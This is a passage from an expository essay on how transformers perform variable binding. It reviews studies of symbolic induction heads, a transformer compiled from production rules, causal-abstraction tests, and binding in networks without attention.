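Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* gives more direct evidence of an effect on accuracy. Wessel followed the same three stages in three families of models as the number of examples grew. The stages were present and functional well before the models became accurate, and the contribution of individual heads grew up to eightfold between one example and ten. By copying activations between prompts with different numbers of examples, Wessel raised accuracy from 17% to 88% on prompts with one example, and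 from 1% to 56% on prompts with none. Another version of the abstract reports that activations from the induction stage also worked in prompts that shared no tokens with the original. This should not happen if the activations contained particular tokens.

### How abstract the variables are

The outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads contain some information about tokens, so Yang and colleagues trained a probe to identify the variable from these outputs in prompts with one set of tokens, then tested it on prompts with entirely different tokens. The probe identified the variable correctly 98.6% of the time for the abstraction heads and 98.1% for the induction heads, so part of each output represents the variable independently of its value. The outputs fitted the pattern for variables better when the model answered correctly than when it made a mistake, especially in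 the symbolic induction heads, where the correlation was 0.63 for correct answers and 0.49 for mistakes.

In all the ABA-type patterns, A is the first item in the group, so the variable A may be a code for the first position, much like the ordering IDs that models use to track people and drinks. Such a code works whatever item fills the position, and the model still has to infer from the examples which position the last item copies. The results don't show that the model represents A more abstractly than this.

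The proposal also assumes a binding that it does not explain, since retrieval works only if the model has already marked "wo" as A and "fe" as B. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model adds these marks to the residual stream in the same way as binding IDs. Their measurements of the retrieval heads' keys are consistent with this, but they did not trace how the model adds the marks.

Symbolic induction heads mostly differ from ordinary induction heads. Across the heads of Llama-3.1 70B, symbolic induction scores correlated at only 0.11 with ordinary induction scores, but at 0.86 with a measure of how much a head contributes to function vectors. Function vectors make a model perform a task when an experimenter adds them to a prompt without examples. They may therefore work partly by representing which variable comes next.

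The mechanisms are common but not universal. Yang and colleagues tested 13 models. Those from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families had all three kinds of head and completed the patterns almost perfectly when given ten examples. The four GPT-2 models did worse, and they had very few symbol abstraction heads for ABA and none that reached statistical significance for ABB.

Harder tasks give mixed evidence about how general the heads are. In one task, the model saw changes such as "i j k" to "i j l", where the last letter moves one step along the alphabet, and had to change a new string in the same way. The three stages appeared again, but the answer may be a letter that isn't in the prompt. The model seems to retrieve the corresponding letter first and then compute its neighbour in the alphabet in later feed-forward layers.

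In another task, the model had to give synonyms or antonyms. The same stages appeared, but symbolic induction heads that contributed a lot to one relation tended to contribute little to the other (the correlation between their scores was −0.63). Llama-3.1 70B seems to use partly separate heads for each relation, whereas a computer program could use one procedure for both, with the relation as an input.

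### Learning the pattern from scratch

It is hard to tell from a pretrained model how such variables arise, because its training data contain so many kinds of text. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that even a two-layer transformer can learn abstract templates. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* looks more closely at the conditions under which these variables arise, using 12-layer transformers that learned ABA and ABB problems from scratch.

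These models developed symbol abstraction heads but neither of the other two kinds. At the end of the prompt, they kept the two items of the unfinished group in separate subspaces. Later layers rotated these subspaces according to the rule so that the right item ended up in the directions that determine the output. Two transformers can therefore continue the same pattern by different methods.

To measure how much a model relied on a general code for the rule, the researchers changed the vector at the third item of the example. They subtracted the average vector for ABA and added the one for ABB, or the reverse, and counted how often the answer switched to the one the other rule requires. They ran this test when the model first reached 95% accuracy.

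| Tokens in the vocabulary | Rules in training | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 500 or more | 2 | Close to 100% |

More varied data thus led to a more general code, and networks without attention showed a similar effect. The model with 100 tokens and two rules solved new problems correctly, but almost none of its answers switched, so it must have used some other method. After much longer training, it also developed the general code.

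Correct answers to new problems are therefore weak evidence for rules over variables if the tokens are familiar. A stricter test reverses the roles that tokens had in training. In one version, half of the tokens appeared only as A during training and the other half only as B. When the roles were reversed, models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, but models with a large vocabulary still applied the rule correctly. The infants, by contrast, were tested on syllables that had not appeared in the training sentences at all.

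### A transformer compiled from rules

In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) wrote rules in a language for production systems and translated the rules into the weights of a transformer. Touretzky and Hinton had built this type of program from neuron-like units.

The network's task is to infer a template from one example and apply it to new material. The template might turn a passive sentence into logical notation, or it might rearrange meaningless symbols, as in this prompt:

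```
Q ga ti V li na A li na V ga ti Q wo fe V de ko ba A
```

Q marks the start of a question, A the start of an answer, and V separates two phrases. The first answer swaps the phrases around V, so the network should continue with "de ko ba V wo fe". The phrases can differ in length, which makes the task harder than ABA. The network has to treat "de ko ba" as one unit and also write it out one syllable at a time.

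A first set of rules divides the prompt into parts and records the result at every position. For the new question, the records include the following:

| Symbol | Region | Field | First in its field |
|---|---|---|---|
| wo | New question | First phrase | Yes |
| fe | New question | First phrase | No |
| V | New question | Separator | Yes |
| de | New question | Second phrase | Yes |
| ko | New question | Second phrase | No |
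| ba | New question | Second phrase | No |

Suppose the network has just written "de" and has to continue the phrase. One rule does this. In words, with N for the position that the rule updates and n for the position that supplies the information, it is:

```
IF   the symbol before n is the symbol at N
AND  the symbol before n is in the new question
AND  n is not the first in its field
THEN copy the symbol and field from n to N
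     and mark N as part of the new answer
```

Only "ko" in the new question meets all three conditions, so the network writes "ko" next. A compiler, a program that translates one language into another, turns the rule's condition into a query and a key, and its action into a value.

| | Content |
|---|---|
| Query at N | Previous symbol "de", previous region "new question", not first |
| Key at "ko" | Previous symbol "de", previous region "new question", not first |
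| Value at "ko" | Symbol "ko", field "second phrase" |

A second compiler turns these symbolic descriptions into numbers. Smolensky and colleagues give each variable, such as "field", its own subspace of the residual stream, and each value, such as "second phrase", its own vector in that subspace. The weight matrices then produce the required queries, keys and values from these vectors. If the vectors for the variables' values are orthogonal and have length 1, the dot product of a query and a key equals the number of conditions that hold. In the example, it is 3 at "ko" and at most 2 elsewhere. The network uses discrete attention, with weights of 0 or 1, so it retrieves only "ko".

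As Smolensky and colleagues point out, the rule for continuing a phrase does the same thing as an ordinary induction head. The rules for starting the next phrase are more abstract. After the network has written "de ko ba V", it takes two steps:

1. It looks in the first answer for the field that comes after the separator. This is the first phrase, and the network stores the name of the field, not the syllables "ga ti" that fill it there.
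2. It looks in the new question for the start of the field with that name, and copies "wo".

An ordinary induction head would look for an earlier V and copy whatever came after it, which in this prompt is "li", "ga" or "de", but never "wo". The compiled network produces "wo" by first retrieving a role and then the role's current filler. The symbolic induction heads and retrieval heads in Llama divide the work in much the same way, although nobody programmed them to.

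In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing in Transformers*, a presentation of the same work, Smolensky and colleagues report that the network performs its task perfectly. They call it 100% explainable because they designed every connection. They also prove that their rule language is Turing-universal, meaning it can express any computation that a computer program can. Like Loom, the network shows what transformer-like parts can compute. Smolensky and colleagues state that it does not address what a transformer can learn.

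### Where ordinary transformers fall short

Ordinary language models did much worse on this task when Smolensky and colleagues tested them in September and October 2024. With one example per prompt, GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 48% and Llama-3.1 70B 12%. Much stronger models have since replaced these, but the Llama result is still informative because Yang and colleagues found that the same model completes ABA and ABB patterns 95% of the time. Their test used different prompts and gave two examples instead of one. Even so, the three kinds of head evidently don't enable the model to apply every template.

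Smolensky and colleagues also trained three small transformers on the task from scratch. The training problems had one, two or four phrases, with one, two or four symbols each.

| Test problems | Accuracy of the three transformers |
|---|---|
| Similar to those in training | 86% to nearly 100% |
| Phrases of seven symbols | 63–71% |
| Seven phrases | 18–33% |
| Symbols that training had used only in simple copying problems | 0.5–0.7% |

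The last row resembles the test of variable binding that uses names a model can repeat but has never seen in such a sentence. The models failed it almost completely. Smolensky and colleagues infer that what the models learned was tied to the particular symbols in their training problems rather than to abstract patterns. The symbols in this test were capital letters, which training had used only for copying, so the models may also have failed because they had learned to treat capitals as a signal to copy. More varied training might remove this association, as a larger vocabulary did for the reversed roles in ABA problems.

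Other limits come from the architecture. The compiled network has three features that a standard transformer lacks: its attention is discrete, it can repeat a group of layers until a condition holds, and it passes its full state from one position to the next. Smolensky and colleagues compare the last feature to recurrent versions of the transformer. When the compiled network has written "ba", the next position starts with a record that "ba" belongs to the second phrase of the new answer. In an ordinary language model, the next position starts with only the token "ba". The model can retrieve the rest by attending to earlier positions, but each layer can use only what lower layers have computed there, so the model may have to work out again which phrase it is writing.

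## Whether attention supplies genuine variable binding

Researchers have found tags, lookbacks and symbol abstraction heads inside trained transformers, and in all of them attention does the matching. An argument that attention supplies variable binding could run as follows:

1. A system binds variables if causal tests show that it can link any value to a variable on the spot, keep several links apart, use the same operation for every value and replace an old value with a new one.
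2. Trained transformers pass these tests.
3. Attention is what enables them to pass.

Each premise has critics, and they don't all want to reject the same conclusion.

### Implementing a symbol system

Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept the first two premises and still deny that the theory of neural networks adds anything to an explanation of thought. On their view, a network that reasons systematically does so by implementing a classical symbol system, much as a chip implements a C program. The program explains what `*ptr` returns, and that explanation would be the same on a different chip. This "mere implementation" objection is consistent with the first premise, because a network that implements a system with variables does bind variables.

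Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, rejected the charge, along with the opposite view that rules and symbols have no place in a theory of the mind. He argued that the symbolic description is only approximately true. One memory fetch in a symbolic model may correspond to many small numerical operations in a network. Hard rules can describe what the network is competent to do, but the network works by satisfying many soft constraints at once rather than by applying those rules, so its behaviour typically deviates from the rules. Smolensky also wrote that it was "far from clear" whether networks had enough computational power for high-level tasks.

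The two views lead to different predictions about errors. On a working chip, `*ptr` returns what the program requires, and an engineer needs physics only to explain a breakdown. Softmax attention makes errors even when it is working normally. The current value of `x` loses weight as old values accumulate, even if its key matches best. The rule "return the current value of `x`" can't explain why old values matter, but the softmax formula can be used to calculate how much they do. Loom, the transformer with hand-set weights, is closer to a mere implementation, because Turkcan sharpened the scores and rounded the results until such effects disappeared.

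McCoy and colleagues defend Smolensky's position under the name "limitivism", the view that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but only approximate them in practice. They leave open whether the limit involves more training, larger networks, higher precision or less noise. As evidence, they note that about one in ten of their edits to role-filler pairs in GPT-OSS-20b failed. This alone is weak support, because an edit can fail if the researchers have chosen slightly wrong roles, even when the network's structure is exact.

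Their sentence decoder provides better evidence. It was trained only on the model's real vectors but did better on the idealised imitations, so it apparently relied on a structure that the real vectors have only approximately. McCoy and colleagues add that the deviations from this structure may be useful, since they could let a network combine rules with the statistical side of language. Even an exact neural implementation might differ from a conventional program in important ways, for instance because gradient descent can learn it.

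In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) use the vision scientist David Marr's levels of analysis to distinguish the roles of symbols and neural networks. For "Who loves jam?", the computational level specifies the right answer, the person the text links with jam. The algorithmic level specifies how a system finds that person, for example by order of mention or by a copied name. Griffiths and colleagues argue that symbolic systems describe the problem well at the computational level, and that neural networks provide an increasingly complete account of how minds approximate the solution.

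The main reason Griffiths and colleagues give is that networks now show the behaviour that used to count as evidence for symbols in the human mind. In one study, for example, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 wrote had a syntactic structure that did not match any sentence in its training data. If a network without built-in symbols can do this, the same behaviour in people doesn't show that they use symbols. Griffiths and colleagues also note that transformers can be seen as implementing memory addressing, because information at one position can direct attention to another.

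They conclude that support for symbols at the algorithmic level will need new kinds of evidence, including a better understanding of how networks might implement symbolic systems. The interventions on binding IDs and lookbacks are evidence of this kind. A year later, McCoy, one of the five authors, went further and concluded with other colleagues that symbols are important in the networks' internal processing as well as in their training.

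### A pointer in the analyst's map

All these positions assume that researchers can tell which algorithm a network runs. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, under a loose definition of computation, almost any physical object runs almost any program, because an analyst can pair the states of one with the states of the other. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes the usual answer, that the object must also have the program's causal structure. If one step had gone differently, the later steps would have changed as the program requires. Interchange interventions test for this, so they ought to rule out arbitrary pairings.

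Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that causal tests don't prevent them unless the analyst also restricts the mapping. Suppose an analyst claims that a network answers the jam question with a pointer that means "second person". The test then has three steps:

1. A reversible function translates the network's internal vector into new coordinates, some of which the analyst labels "pointer".
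2. The analyst replaces those coordinates with the ones from another text, where the pointer should mean "first person".
3. The function translates the result back into an internal vector, and the network continues.

If the function can be arbitrarily complicated, it can do the lookup itself. The rest of the vector still contains enough information to identify the whole text, so the function can determine that the first person is Ann and return whichever vector makes the network answer "Ann". The intervention then succeeds as predicted, although the network never followed a pointer.

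Under the theorem's assumptions, such a function exists for any algorithm and any network. The inputs must be countable, as texts are. The network must solve the task, and its vectors at every layer must preserve all the information about the input. For each possible answer, every layer must have some vector that leads to it, and the network must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for language models.

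They also found such functions in practice. In one example from their task, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The next word should be "Juana". The hypothetical algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order in which the names recur. With a flexible non-linear function, the intervention produced the predicted answer 100% of the time in Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Such functions also aligned the algorithm with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which had never learned the task.

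Linear functions, which can only rotate the vector space, gave more sensible results. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, they came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model's own did. But they sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that a linear function can also add something that isn't in the model. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify the intuition that linear functions are the right ones. They call this a dilemma, because researchers may miss information that the network stores in another form if they allow only linear functions, but learn nothing if they allow any function.

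Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but question what follows from it. They discuss a task with two pairs of pictures, in which the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Another circuit checks the first pair but computes the final answer directly from all four pictures. This circuit doesn't record whether the second pair matches, but an analyst can infer it from the first result and the final answer. For example, if the first pair matches and the answer is no, the second pair doesn't match. By treating the inferred value as a variable, the analyst can map the circuit onto the algorithm.

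Changing the result for the first pair changes the answer in the algorithm but not in the circuit, where the answer doesn't depend on that stored result. To make the mapping work, the analyst therefore has to replace the function that computes the circuit's answer. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that the circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the mapping shows how to control the circuit. But they think calling this an implementation explains little about how the circuit works.

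Geiger and colleagues argue that a good explanation also predicts what the system will do with new inputs. For example, if a child compares shapes and faces by checking each pair, the child should also succeed with arrows. They cite work in which variables found with linear functions helped predict how a language model would handle variations of a task, such as prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. An artificial mapping does not help with such predictions. Sutter and colleagues found this weakness in their own functions, which did badly on sentences with names absent from the functions' training data.

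The first premise should therefore be restricted, so that a causal test supports binding only if the mapping is simple and also works on inputs that the researchers did not use to find it. Much of the evidence from language models meets this standard. When Prakash and colleagues made Llama answer "beer", they copied a whole vector from one run to another without translating it, so no mapping could have supplied the drink. The same kind of swap also worked between unrelated stories. Feng and Steinhardt only added and subtracted averages. The label is still open to interpretation, because "first drink" is the researchers' description of the copied vector, and another description might fit the same results.

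### Unreliable lookups

The second premise is harder to assess because the lookups in trained transformers are graded. In long lists, for example, models combine imprecise information about order with information about the words themselves, and they sometimes return an item next to the right one. A computer's variable either has a value or doesn't, so a critic could argue that these models do something that only resembles binding.

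Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar puzzle about representation. By the criteria they adopt, an internal state represents something if it has information about it, if the system uses that information, and if the state can be wrong. Suppose a network treats one pair of different pictures as the same. We could say that it runs an algorithm for comparing pictures and misrepresents that pair, or that it perfectly runs another algorithm with this exception written into it. Strictly speaking, the second description is the accurate one. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the first may still explain more if it is simpler and predicts better, or if the larger system treats the exception as an error and tends to correct it.

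By this standard, some errors look like imperfect binding. When Qwen2.5-7B failed to track reassigned variables, almost all of its wrong answers were old values of the right variable. The simplest description is that the model retrieved a value for the right variable but selected an outdated one. A model with no link between variables and values would have returned other variables' values much more often.

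Wu and colleagues' transformer, by contrast, had a first-line shortcut that gave right answers on programs of about the usual length without using the links between the variables. Accuracy, whether high or low, is therefore a poor guide to the second premise, which has to be tested separately for each model and task.

The definition of binding requires the same operation for every value, but allows that operation to fail sometimes. Errors that increase with the number of items or the distance between them are therefore compatible with binding, just as people lose track of a long list of names. Errors that depend on the particular value are stronger evidence against binding, because they suggest that the model has learned about those values instead of a general operation.

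Marcus bases his current criticism on errors of this second kind. In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, an essay in Communications of the ACM, he repeats his argument, which he has made since 1998, that networks generalise within the range of their training data but tend to fail outside it. *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* argues that neural networks are good at learning but weak at generalisation, that symbolic systems are the reverse, and that the best systems should therefore combine the two. For instance, when a language model writes a Python program and a computer runs it, the computer binds the program's variables, so attention doesn't have to.

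There is evidence on both sides of Marcus's claim. Binding IDs work across many names, and Llama-3.1 70B continued ABA patterns made of random tokens. But the small transformers that Smolensky and colleagues trained almost never rearranged symbols that had appeared only in copying problems. Griffiths and colleagues add that capitalisation, misspellings or a change of tone can alter how language models respond to dangerous requests, which they call piecemeal behaviour. They also point out that people are imperfect by the same standard. Like language models, people judge the logic of an argument less accurately when their knowledge of the world interferes.

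In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus returns to a 2025 Apple paper on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. The language models tested there solved it with a few disks and failed with many. It is hard to interpret this result as a failure of binding. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks. A system that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would finish without an error in only 36% of attempts, even if it used the same general procedure throughout. To show that binding fails, a test has to change the values while keeping the number of steps the same.

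### Networks without attention

In a transformer, the third premise is true almost by construction, because attention is the only operation that moves information between positions. A model can't link "Pete" to "jam" without it. The premise is more interesting as a claim about neural networks in general, where it has two parts: attention might be sufficient for binding, and it might be necessary.

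Li and Webb examined both parts in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, the study in which transformers learned ABA and ABB patterns from scratch. Their main measure is the flip rate, the share of answers that switch when the average vector for one rule replaces the average vector for the other. A high flip rate indicates a general code for the rule.

Attention was not enough for variable binding. A transformer trained on 200 different problems had a flip rate near 0%, while one with the same architecture trained on 100,000 reached 100%. The models trained on 200 problems also failed on new ones, so they had memorised their training data. In another comparison, every model did well on problems like those in training, but the number of tokens with a fixed role varied. The flip rate fell from 98% when no token had a fixed role to almost zero when all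 of them did. With fixed roles, a model can get the right answer by learning which tokens are As and which are Bs, without a code that covers both.

Network size also mattered. With a vocabulary of only 50 tokens, a 12-layer transformer needed about 6.5 times as much training to develop the general code as it did to become accurate. A two-layer transformer with half a million parameters took longer to become accurate, but by then its flip rate was already 96%. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacked the capacity for the statistical solution that the large one found first.

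One study tested whether attention was necessary by changing or removing the parts of the transformer that seem most useful for binding. It trained these networks on five million problems with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens.

| Network | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 100% |
| Separate feed-forward weights at each position | 100% |
| The same matrix for queries, keys and values | 100% |
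| A small network instead of the dot product | About 90% |
| No attention | 100% |

The third row is surprising if we think of keys as addresses and values as contents, since a single vector has to serve as both. That vector can contain the word in some directions and its place in others, so the head can match on the word while its output matrix passes on only the place. A transformer can thus keep address and content apart without separate matrices for them. The fourth row is harder to compare with the others because that network was trained with a different learning rate and batch size.

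The network in the last row is a multilayer perceptron, a stack of feed-forward layers. It receives the vectors for all the tokens joined into one long vector, so its first layer can combine any token with any other. It reached 100% accuracy in all five runs, but needed about 40,000 training steps to reach its maximum, compared with 20,000 for the transformer.

Li and Webb repeated the comparison on a task closer to the jam question. Each input lists two people with one attribute each, then repeats one of the people, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". The real experiments used arbitrary tokens in new pairs. This time Li and Webb swapped the average vectors for "the question is about the first pair" and "the question is about the second pair", and tested the swap on people they had left out of the averages. The flip rate was 100% in both the transformer and the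 network without attention. The transformer's flip rate again depended on how varied the data was, at 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens and close to 100% with the larger ones.

### What fixed places make possible

How the network without attention does this is unknown, as Li and Webb acknowledge. But it is easy to see how such a network could do it when every input has five tokens in the same five places. It could compare the last token with the first, and set a switch s to 1 if they are the same and to 0 if they are different. If a₁ and a₂ are numbers between 0 and 10 that stand for the two attributes, two feed-forward units are enough to select the right one:

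answer = ReLU(a₁ − 10(1 − s)) + ReLU(a₂ − 10s)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose 3 stands for "friendly" and 5 for "tall". If s is 1, the sum is 3 + 0 = 3, or "friendly". If s is 0, the sum is 0 + 5 = 5, or "tall". Changing the switch s changes the answer to the other attribute whatever the words are, so a network of this kind would have a flip rate of 100%.

The network meets the definition of binding in that it can connect any person with any attribute, uses the same operation for all of them, and doesn't change its weights. But the link between a person and an attribute comes from the wiring, which always pairs the second token with the first and the fourth with the third. The network only has to identify which pair the question is about. If the text were "Alice is friendly and Bob is tall", the attributes would be in different positions and the same wiring would select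 the wrong words. The task also never gives anyone a new attribute, so it doesn't test rebinding, and it never has more than two links at once.

The pattern task has similar limits. Even the standard transformers in this study lacked two of the three kinds of head that large language models use for ABA patterns. Li and Webb suspect that the missing heads would emerge only with more varied rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies. Their result shows that networks without attention can learn a general code for a rule, but it does not show whether these networks could learn the rest of what large models do.

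The hardest case for a network without attention is a long text in which the relevant words can be anywhere. Li and Webb's perceptron takes up to 16 tokens of 64 numbers each. Its first matrix turns these 1,024 numbers into 2,048, which takes about two million weights. With the same design scaled to n tokens, that matrix would need 64n × 128n = 8,192n² weights, or about 82 trillion for a text of 100,000 tokens. A transformer's query, key and value matrices stay the same size however long the text is.

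Each position in the perceptron also has its own weights, so what the network learns about a name in one position doesn't automatically apply in another. Marcus found this problem with the identity function. More training data can solve it for short inputs, because every token eventually appears in every position, but long texts have far too many possible arrangements for the data to cover.

Mechanisms other than attention can get around these problems. Recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and reuse the same weights, can also take texts of any length, and McCoy and colleagues found role-filler structure in recurrent networks that had learned to rearrange short lists. Gated DeltaNet keeps track of overwritten variables in long programs without softmax. But it stores values under keys and retrieves them with queries, which supports the view that binding over long texts needs some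 form of addressable memory, though not necessarily a transformer's.

Li and Webb's experiments would bear more directly on language models if the pairs appeared at unpredictable places among irrelevant words, and if the test lists were longer than any in training. A perceptron would have no trained weights for words beyond its training length. Li and Webb's type of transformer would have a milder version of this problem. It learns a separate vector for each position, so the vectors for later positions would be untrained, but it could still apply the matrices that match one word with another.
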